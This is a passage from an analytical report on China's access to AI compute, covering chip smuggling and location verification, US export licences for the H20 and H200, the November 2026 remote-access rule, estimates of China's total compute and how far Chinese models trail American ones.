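The November 2026 rule that requires licences for most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil may do more. It lets officials question buyers before the chips leave instead of looking for the chips afterwards, though officials will still need to judge whether the buyers are telling the truth. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that the government certify distributors and require the use of approved shipping companies, so that fewer people handle the chips and each has a reason to comply. CNAS also proposes paying whistleblowers a share of the fines. Many people in a diversion scheme know about it,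 and a tip from one of them could save BIS months of work.

### Checking where a chip is

The dummy servers in the Super Micro case show how easily an inspector checking servers against a list can be fooled. Location verification would instead establish roughly where a chip is by measuring how long it takes to reply to a message from a trusted server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware.

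Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore messages a chip and gets a reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 400 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. Kuala Lumpur is within that distance, but a reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. Extra delay can make a chip seem further away than it is, but nothing can make the signal arrive sooner. The method therefore works best for confirming that a chip is near a trusted server and is poor at finding one that has disappeared.

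In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that reports the health of chips and estimates their location partly from network delays. Nvidia first made it optional, then reportedly required it for new official cloud partners in Southeast Asia. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that all neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install it. The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips so far, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, and Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery.

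That is a small share of the chips in use, and Nvidia has not said what will happen to customers who don't comply. An owner in China can leave the software off. BIS would then know that a chip had stopped reporting, which is useful if the buyer has to explain its absence before ordering more, but BIS would not get the chip back. The scheme also largely misses the hundreds of thousands of accelerators that may already be in China. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would put pressure on the whole industry to adopt such checks, and advocacy groups including the Center for AI Safety are campaigning for it. Congress had not passed it by early December.

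### Nvidia's defence

Nvidia says it has always followed the rules and points to cases in which it alerted the authorities. No prosecutor has accused the company itself of helping smugglers. Jensen Huang used to say he had seen no evidence of diversion, but told the Senate in December that smuggling does happen, "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". That describes the supply chain fairly, since Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips to companies that build them into servers for resale. It excuses Nvidia less when new companies place very large orders, because Nvidia also decides which cloud firms get official partner status and better access to scarce chips.

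The company also argues that the amounts are trivial. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases involved less than half of one percent of controlled products, "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's own compute. But court cases cover only smuggling that investigators have found and can prove. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Even half of one percent would be a lot of chips. The spokesperson also said that tens of millions of Nvidia processors were in service in approved countries, and half of one percent of 20 million is 100,000.

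Some Chinese buyers pay $67,000 for a Blackwell, or three times the old price for a server full of A100s. They evidently disagree with Nvidia's last argument, which is that Chinese buyers no longer need smuggled hardware because Huawei's chips have improved.

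## Legal purchases and rented computing abroad

Chinese companies also lawfully buy accelerators that the US government allows Nvidia to sell them, and rent accelerators in data centres outside China. An estimate of China's computing power has to count the two separately, because purchased chips add to the country's own stock, while the owners of rented chips can cut off access.

### Chips designed to fit the rules

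Nvidia's A800 and H800, which BIS barred with its October 2023 rule, had full arithmetic speed, so an H800 counts as a whole H100-equivalent.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which has much weaker arithmetic. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 2,370, about half the main limit of 4,800. But its memory delivers 4 terabytes per second, more than an H100's. A stock of 100,000 H20s counts as only 15,000 H100-equivalents, even though it has the memory bandwidth of about 120,000 H100s, and bandwidth matters more than arithmetic for decode.

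Washington barred sales of the H20 in April 2025 and approved them again in July. China's internet regulator then summoned Nvidia over the chip's security risks, according to The Standard's *Uncertainty around Nvidia chip exports to Beijing*. By December, Beijing had barred government-funded data centres and Chinese technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to a Reuters report in Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025).

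The latest compliant product is the RTX PRO 5500, a card for professional workstations. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million at about $11,400 each, mainly for inference, but Nvidia may deliver only 5% to 10% of them (Reuters, in The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*). If the card's TPP is just under 4,800, each is equivalent to about 0.3 H100s. Deliveries of 150,000 to 300,000 cards would then add 45,000 to 90,000 H100-equivalents, so the $35 billion in orders is better evidence of demand than of supply.

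### The H200

In December 2025 President Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, with a 25% fee. The rule followed on 15 January 2026, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Federal Register, 2026). The H200 qualifies with a TPP of about 15,800, as does AMD's MI325X, narrowly, at about 20,900. Nvidia's newer B200, at 36,000, doesn't.

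The exporter must certify, among other things, that:

- the sales won't delay American orders or take foundry capacity from chips meant for American users;
- shipments to China won't exceed half of what American customers have received of the same product;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from each batch;
- the buyer will screen remote users of the chips.

Chris McGuire, the former White House official, still objects that any such sale leaves American firms with fewer Nvidia chips and shrinks the American lead, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled*.

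Nvidia hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 H200 chips by mid-February 2026, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). The US State Department delayed licences by pressing for tougher conditions, according to The Standard's *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review*. Beijing then withheld its own approval. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips eight months after licences became available, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*.

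On 5 November 2026, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland. The report, which CNA published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, attributes the figure to two unnamed people. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so the stockpile would amount to about 600,000 H100-equivalents, almost as much as Epoch AI's estimate of everything smuggled through 2025.

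If all 600,000 were exported under licence, then under the export rule Nvidia must have shipped at least 1.2 million H200s to American customers. That is a lot for a chip that was in very limited production in December 2025, but Nvidia doesn't publish how many it shipped to them.

The size of China's H200 supply depends on the stage at which an analyst counts it:

| Stage | H200s |
|---|---|
| Licensed by Washington, if about ten firms may each buy 100,000 | up to 1 million |
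| In storage in Hong Kong | about 600,000 |
| Beijing's reported limit on approvals | fewer than 200,000 |
| Delivered, at about 10,000 for each of several companies | tens of thousands |

Only the last row adds to the compute that Chinese companies can use today, and some of those chips may not be on the mainland. Chinese regulators have told companies that they can keep and use H200s in Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border, according to a Financial Times report in The Standard.

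US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the new licences can cover shipments to it. A Chinese company that wanted to send H200s to its own data centre in Malaysia would still face the old presumption of denial. Shipping to Hong Kong therefore fits both governments' rules, which may be why the chips are there. But at 1.4 kW each, 600,000 chips would need 840 MW of power, which would be hard to find in such a crowded city.

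### Why Beijing holds back imports

Beijing wants Chinese companies to keep buying Chinese chips. According to Business Standard, officials considered requiring companies to buy domestic chips in a set ratio to their H200s. In July 2026 The Information reported, according to CNA, that companies could get limited numbers of H200s for training but should prioritize Chinese processors for inference. This split is consistent with the domestic chips' weakness in training.

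Beijing also has reason to doubt that the supply would last. Washington banned the H20 and allowed it again within three months, and it could ban the H200 too. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington said in January that China was committed to "basing its national development on its own strengths", RTÉ reports. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) mentions reports that Washington hid trackers in some chip shipments. These reports make Beijing's security concerns easier to defend, though the concerns may be partly a pretext.

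The case for protecting domestic suppliers is weak while they can already sell nearly everything they make. A company that can't get an H200 may not get an Ascend 950DT either. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, or over $110,000 per chip, about three times the price a year earlier. Beijing is giving up a lot of compute now to avoid becoming dependent on Nvidia again, and it could reverse that choice much faster than SMIC could build a fab.

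### Renting accelerators abroad

A Chinese company can also use accelerators that never enter China. A cloud provider in Malaysia, for example, buys the chips and runs the data centre. The customer's engineers log in from China, copy their data to the servers, train the model and download the weights. At 10 gigabits per second, a model with a trillion one-byte weights takes about 13 minutes to download.

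Washington long allowed Chinese companies to rent computing abroad because its export rules covered goods. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing only computing capacity fell outside the rules because the provider ships nothing to the user.

The largest known contract was between the American company Oracle and Tencent. On 30 September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Tencent would rent about 100,000 advanced chips in Oracle's data centres in Southeast Asia for five years, at a cost of about $7 billion. That comes to $70,000 per chip, or $1.60 an hour:

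$7 billion / (100,000 chips × 5 years × 8,760 hours) ≈ $1.60

Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis had estimated $2.35 an hour for an H100 on a one-year contract. Tencent's lower price could mean that the chips were old or that it got a large discount for committing to five years. Neither Oracle nor Tencent named the chips. The contract covered 100,000 H100-equivalents if they were H100s, or about 227,000 if they were B200s.

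Oracle cancelled the deal within weeks, after US officials raised concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Oracle scraps US$7 billion deal to lease chips to Tencent, FT Says*. Chinese officials were also unhappy with the deal, and senior officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, visited the company and asked it to support Chinese chips.

Other contracts continue. Tencent rented B200s near Osaka, Japan, in December 2025. ByteDance and Alibaba have large contracts with American providers, and Oracle serves ByteDance from several data centres in Malaysia. Chinese technology companies rent computing abroad mainly to train models, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Insider.

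### American companies with Chinese owners

Some of the chips in Southeast Asia came through American companies with Chinese parents. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified two of these companies. Selling chips to a company in California for use there isn't an export, so Nvidia doesn't need a licence.

The server maker Aivres used to be called Inspur, like its Chinese parent. It changed its name after Washington blacklisted companies in the Inspur group in 2023, but Aivres itself isn't blacklisted. It exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, according to a New York Times analysis cited in Outlook India's *How Nvidia Chips Reach Firms With Chinese Ownership Despite US Curbs*. About $3 billion of that was computers with Blackwell chips, which went to Megaspeed and another Malaysian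 operator, Aolani. Both provide cloud services to Alibaba and ByteDance, according to HeadTopics' *CBS News investigation finds Chinese-owned California firms buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*.

At an assumed $50,000 per chip, $3 billion would buy 60,000 Blackwells, or nearly 140,000 H100-equivalents. Adding these to the smuggling estimates would double-count some chips, because those estimates already include some of Megaspeed's.

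The other company, RiCloud AI, has a parent based in Shenzhen and became an Nvidia partner about ten weeks after it was founded. RiCloud agreed to lease 300 servers with B300 chips to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company better known for importing whisky. According to HeadTopics, Agencia and RiCloud's parent have the same chairman. The US government hasn't accused RiCloud or its parent of wrongdoing, and the lease doesn't show who will use the chips.

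### The remote-access rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim rule to restrict such rentals, and it took effect on 19 November. According to the bureau's announcement, BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

Its main provision applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The limit also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and customers from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. In H100s, it is:

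12 million / 15,800 ≈ 760

The limit of 760 H100s is equivalent to 95 servers with eight chips each. A training run that keeps 50,000 H100s busy for 90 days would take 760 of them about 16 years. For B200s the limit is about 333 chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which was never enforced, would have allowed more than twice as much computing power without a licence.

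Several provisions make the limit harder to avoid:

- BIS adds up the computing power at "linked data centers", sites that share work as one system, even if only a digital connection joins them.
- The limit covers indirect access. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) gives the example of a customer elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company.
- A supplier has to find out how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the centre won't or can't explain, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation.
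- If a data centre later starts serving Chinese customers above the limit, it needs permission even for chips it already has.

Data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule doesn't define "significant", though lawyers expect it to include anything above 12 million TPP.

The second main provision requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports, but they are still subject to the 12 million TPP limit, according to WilmerHale. Oracle can therefore send chips to its data centres in Malaysia without a country licence, but it needs a licence to serve ByteDance there above the limit.

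BIS also exempts computing used only for recommender systems, such as those choosing products in an online shop or videos on a social network. The supplier must report the arrangement, and the exemption doesn't cover systems that generate text, images or software. The same accelerators could run a language model when demand for recommendations is low, so inspectors would need the operator's usage records to detect abuse.

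BIS now says some of these rentals were already illegal. A 2023 rule required a licence to export chips "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS now interprets this to include exports to a data centre where such a company uses more than half the computing power, and that it tells violators to report themselves. Two weeks before the rule, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its cloud customers to sell at least 51% of their capacity to non-Chinese companies. That would keep them below BIS's threshold of one half, but not necessarily below 12 million TPP.

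### What could weaken the rule

A Chinese company could spread its work over many small data centres. To use 100,000 H100s without a licence, it would need at least 132 unlinked sites, none with other Chinese customers. This could work for inference, because a site at the limit can run 47 copies of a large model if each copy takes 16 H100s. It would help little with training a frontier model, because connecting the sites to train one would probably make them count as linked.

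Hidden ownership is harder to police. A data centre can check a customer's registered shareholders, but those shareholders may hold the shares for someone else. BIS will depend on suppliers and data centres that lose business if they check customers too thoroughly.

Chinese companies could also move to countries not subject to the new country licence, such as Japan. The 12 million TPP limit still applies there, but no official has to approve each shipment. According to The Tech Portal, The Information had expected the rule to name Norway and South Africa as well, but BIS left them out. The limit doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody exports the chips. A Chinese company could therefore rent as many accelerators in Texas as the operator would provide, though the pressure on Oracle suggests that few large American providers would risk it.

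Chips already abroad are another weak point because BIS can't stop a shipment that has arrived. Its main threat is to cut off the operator's future supply, which would deter a growing cloud company more than one that has all the chips it needs.

The rule could also fail in court. The law firm WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of it, and Congress hasn't passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill BIS had supported to give the agency clearer powers over cloud services. Officials could weaken the rule without changing its text, because they will review licences for data centres above the limit case by case.

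If BIS enforces the rule strictly, Chinese companies will lose most of their large overseas Blackwell clusters, which are their best lawful hardware for training. The cancelled Oracle contract was for at least 130 times the limit. Reuters reported on 12 November that Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve overseas capacity before a rule arrived, but contracts signed early still need a licence. Beijing could replace much of the lost computing power by releasing the H200s in Hong Kong, which outnumber the chips in the Oracle contract by six to one. The rule therefore makes Beijing's import policy more harmful to Chinese companies.

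### Reactions

Singapore's government said it was studying the rule and talking to affected companies and US authorities. In *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, Ang (2026) reports that the government called Singapore a trusted business hub and said it did not condone companies using their association with the country to evade other countries' laws. The government also wants to secure access to chips for legitimate local companies, which now need licences that their American competitors don't. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* warns that this licence requirement could push the region towards Chinese suppliers. A large-scale shift is unlikely soon because Huawei can't meet demand at home.

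Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those figures would help investigators compare chip orders with electricity supply, as they have tried to do with Megaspeed. Governments in the region also have a reason to cooperate, because Washington has threatened import restrictions and further licence rules for countries that tolerate evasion (Stan, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

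Beijing's position is mixed. The rule takes computing power away from Chinese companies, but the officials who visited Tencent also wanted them to rent less. In Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick disagree about how much access to chips China should have. Trump called both views acceptable on the day BIS released the rule.

Nvidia lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States. But it had already cut the number of Asian buyers of its AI chips by more than half by July 2026, after the Commerce Department issued guidance in May against supplying Asian subsidiaries of Chinese firms. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. Separation makes it easier for honest operators to stay below the limit, but it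 could also make evasion easier, because BIS would have to establish whether sites that look separate really are.

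## Whether the total is enough to train and run frontier models

### Adding up the sources

By the end of 2025, Chinese companies could use roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, a third of them in data centres abroad. In the table, the smuggling figures come from Epoch AI and the others from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

| Source, to the end of 2025 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
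| Chips from Chinese designers | 560,000 | 904,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Legal imports | 395,000 | 460,000 | 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1,600,000 |
| All chips inside China | 1.2 million | 2.0 million | 3.3 million |
| Rented abroad | 600,000 | 1,030,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Everything | 1.8 million | 3.1 million | 5.1 million |

The ranges for the totals add up the low and high ends of the rows, which exaggerates the uncertainty because the four estimates are unlikely to all err in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the range for the overall total is closer to 2.4 to 4.3 million.

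Smuggling adds the most uncertainty to the total, with a gap of 1.3 million H100-equivalents between its low and high values, and rented capacity adds almost as much. Legal imports add little because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. A register of who rents accelerators in Southeast Asia would therefore improve the estimate far more than better data on Huawei.

The same chips could easily appear in two rows. If the accelerators missing from Megaspeed's sites never left Southeast Asia, and Chinese companies rent them there, they belong only in the rental row. Epoch AI's allowance for undetected smuggling also magnifies any mistake about Megaspeed. Counting half of the company's 111,000 disputed H100-equivalents, multiplying by 80% for accuracy and dividing by a 25% detection rate adds about 180,000 to the diversion estimate.

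It would also be a mistake to add the dies that TSMC made for Huawei, worth 600,000 to 870,000 H100-equivalents, to the total, because the first row already includes the Ascends that contain them. Ascends make up about 700,000 of that row's 904,000 H100-equivalents, so much of China's "domestic" compute at the end of 2025 may have come from a foundry in Taiwan.

ChinaTalk also estimated the total from demand and got the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, the same as its supply-side count. It estimated that Chinese AI services kept the equivalent of 237,000 H100s busy around the clock, which would take 431,000 if serving chips are busy 55% of the time. It then added 128,000 for training and divided the sum by 20%, the assumed share of all Chinese AI chips in use at any moment. The match is weak confirmation because the result depends heavily on that share. A share of 10% would give 5.6 million,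 and 30% would give 1.9 million. The method also allows for idle serving chips twice, in both the 55% and the 20%. Without the 55% adjustment, the total would be only 1.8 million.

If Epoch AI's forecast is right, Huawei will add 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. The H200s delivered so far add tens of thousands more. Together they would bring the stock inside China to about 3 million, not counting new smuggling or chips from other Chinese designers. Releasing the H200s stored in Hong Kong would add another 600,000.

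### China's share of the world's compute

According to Epoch AI, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts the US share at about 75%. The 2 million H100-equivalents shown for China in the table are also about a tenth of the roughly 20 million in the world at the end of 2025. Counting rented chips raises China's share to about 15%.

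Individual American companies have comparable amounts. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Google owned about 5 million.

The gap in new production is wider. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so Huawei's 880,000 would be less than 4% as much, or 6% using the high estimate for Huawei and the low estimate for Nvidia. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and its average chip is more than six times as fast.

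If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, the computing power it produces could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. This assumes, as Epoch AI does, that Nvidia gets 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in each of the next two years. In 2026, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so its total computing power would be about 200 times Huawei's. In 2028, it would have 11 times as much HBM and 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for a total about 100 times Huawei's. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output would be 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

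Comparing two companies leaves out other chipmakers in both countries. Including Cambricon, T-Head and other Chinese designers would raise the Chinese figure, but including Google's own accelerators, called TPUs, would raise the American one by more. Broadcom, which supplies TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than twice Huawei's expected output for the whole year.

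Other estimates of Huawei's output are lower. David Feith, in a paper on the Hudson Institute's website, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, or 1% to 2% of American production. The Council on Foreign Relations, another American think tank, writes that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. That doesn't fit Epoch AI's figures, because a hundred times its figure of 880,000 for Huawei is 88 million, close to the total Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

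People who rate Huawei more highly mainly reply that peak arithmetic performance is the wrong measure. Liao's *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* argues that Huawei's compute should be judged by the linked system, with its pooled memory and optical network, instead of by the single chip. System design does affect how well a given stock of chips performs, but Epoch AI's 25-fold gap in 2026 is far larger than any difference in utilisation between published training runs.

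The extra logic dies that Patel and colleagues expect from SMIC wouldn't close the gap as long as memory limits production. In an Epoch AI scenario where China's memory makers expand much faster than expected, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. That single year's output would still be at least six times all the compute inside China at the end of 2025.

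### The size of a training run

Multiplying chips, peak speed, utilisation and seconds shows how many operations 100,000 H100-equivalents perform in 90 days at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic:

100,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.78 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶

In 8-bit arithmetic, the same cluster would do twice as much, or half the chips would be enough.

*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates the computation in two Chinese training runs, using the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per token for each weight used. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 uses about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token and trained on 35 trillion tokens, which gives 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot hasn't said how many tokens it used, so Cunningham assumes 35 trillion again and gets 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.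 The assumption is reasonable, since DeepSeek's V4-Pro trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to Tom's Hardware.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how much compute they used to train their newest models. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at around 5 × 10²⁶ operations, including heavy post-training.

| Model | Estimated operations | Time on the 100,000-chip cluster |
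|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 3 days |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 7 days |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 146 days |

The Chinese figures cover only the final pretraining run. Cunningham thinks that run may account for a fifth or less of the computation in a development programme, which also includes experiments, smaller test models and post-training. Even so, a K3-sized programme of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would take the cluster only about five weeks.

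China has at least one site of nearly this size. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds Ascend 910B and 910C chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s. If Huawei could use all of them for one training run at 30% utilisation, the run would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, eight times as many as Kimi K3 needed but well under half of Grok 4's total. The world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger.

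Cunningham also estimates that a cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, Huawei's newest chips, could train a K3-sized model in about 49 days, or anywhere from 33 to 146 depending on utilisation and faults. Finishing in 90 days would take about 27,000 chips. At the same efficiency, a run the size of Grok 4's would take about 570,000, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 320,000 of them in 2026. Domestic chips are therefore enough for the models that Chinese labs train now, but not for one that needs as much compute as the largest American model of 2025, unless the run took much longer.

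A national total also overstates what any single lab can use because, as Epoch AI pointed out in 2025, domestic supply is split among many developers. In ChinaTalk's demand estimate, the 128,000 H100-equivalents for training serve five large labs, ten medium-sized ones and several state bodies. By comparison, OpenAI alone used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, and half of its year-end stock would be 850,000 H100-equivalents.

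### The chips behind DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen

DeepSeek reportedly used Huawei chips for some of V4's training, but Cunningham points out that Huawei hasn't specified which stage. ChinaTalk reports that in the unconfirmed leaked transcript, Liang Wenfeng says Huawei allotted DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s. He also says there that larger internet companies need Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips". Chinese media also reported that Liang spoke of relying on Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg story in Fortune (2026).

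Liang equated the 16,000 Ascends with about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. Cunningham finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for serving models, where one Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five Ascends. For large-scale training the ratio is eight or ten to one, so the same Ascends would replace only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s.

DeepSeek's paying customers use an estimated 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. The Huawei Ascends could process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion a day if they ran only V4-Pro, and 11 to 17 trillion if they mostly ran the lighter V4-Flash. So DeepSeek could plausibly serve those customers on the Ascends and keep its Nvidia chips for pretraining. Much of post-training could move to the Ascends too, because most of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating answers, which is the same work as serving customers.

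Moonshot reportedly relied on Nvidia chips for Kimi K3 too, but the evidence that Alibaba did so for its Qwen models is only indirect. Alibaba's chip unit had supplied about 470,000 accelerators by the end of 2025, equivalent to only 70,500 H100s. Alibaba also rents Nvidia chips abroad, and Chinese companies use such capacity mainly for training, so much of Qwen's training probably ran on Nvidia chips.

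Meituan says the Chinese chips it used to train LongCat each had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out Huawei's 910C and 950 series and suggests Meituan used the older 910B or something similar. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 such chips would have needed about 33 days to train LongCat. Meituan says it never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint, which would be a big improvement on DeepSeek's failed attempt in 2025, but it hasn't published the run's duration, utilisation or failure rate. LongCat performs like the smaller American models.

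### How far behind Chinese models are

Nearly all the best open-weight models are Chinese and nearly all the best closed ones are American, so the gap between open and closed models is a good proxy for the gap between the countries. The estimates in the table come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and a Mozilla report summarised in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* from Tom's Hardware.

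| Source | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| UK AISI, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | 7 months |

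Raschka measures the lag of open models by finding the first public closed model that matched an open model's score. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model equalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because no better open model had appeared. Customers could use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service from 23 October, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Measured from that date, the initial lag would have been 52 days.

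A model can look almost level with the leaders and then clearly behind them soon after. In October, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another index, three points below the best closed model. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that by early December it trailed the leaders by 11 to 12 points on that index.

The estimated lag depends more on the choice of test than on the date. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare models for public questions, even unintentionally, when the questions leak into the training data. Old benchmarks also stop distinguishing between good models once they all score close to 100%, which is why SemiAnalysis used different tests for different periods. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought K3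 was about six months behind. He also thought it was better on benchmarks than in practical use, partly because its published scores came from runs at maximum effort.

All these estimates cover only public models. If American labs finish their models three months before release and Chinese labs release theirs immediately, Raschka's estimate of the lag would rise from three months to six. A true lag of six to nine months seems more likely than three.

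### Why the gap in chips is so much larger

A lag in months and a ratio of chips measure different things. Suppose the compute behind the best models triples every year and nothing else improves. A lab seven months behind would then need about 53% as much compute as the leading lab, but it wouldn't need half as many chips as the leading lab's whole country has. The 50,000 Ascend 950DTs in Cunningham's example provide about as much compute as 25,000 H100s, or roughly 1% of the compute inside China.

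But Kimi K3 seems to have taken far less than 53%. Its pretraining used an estimated one-twentieth as many operations as Grok 4, released a year earlier. Better methods must account for much of the difference. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that to make up for their lack of compute, Chinese labs had turned to mixture-of-experts models and sparse attention, which relates each token to only part of the preceding text. K3 sends each token to 16 of its 896 experts. Moonshot says the design turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's did, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. American labs can use the same methods, so the methods narrow the gap only while American labs are slower to adopt them.

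Labs that follow others also need fewer experiments. If the final training run uses a fifth of a programme's compute, the other four-fifths goes largely on experiments and post-training. A lab that can skip half of that four-fifths, because a competitor has published what works or shown that a goal is achievable, cuts its total compute by 40%.

Another shortcut is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The weaker model learns from the stronger model's answers, so it needs fewer of the trial-and-error attempts that make reinforcement learning use so much compute. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek. DeepSeek said in 2025 that it had not deliberately trained its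 R1 model on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages in its training data might contain some.

Anthropic's accusation rests on its own account records, which outsiders can't check. The quantity it alleges would matter for post-training but not for pretraining. At 2,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges contain 32 billion tokens, about 0.1% of a 35-trillion-token training set. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to Kimi K3 but is far from the whole explanation. Distillation also works best for catching up, because it relies on a stronger model's outputs.

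### Serving takes more chips than training

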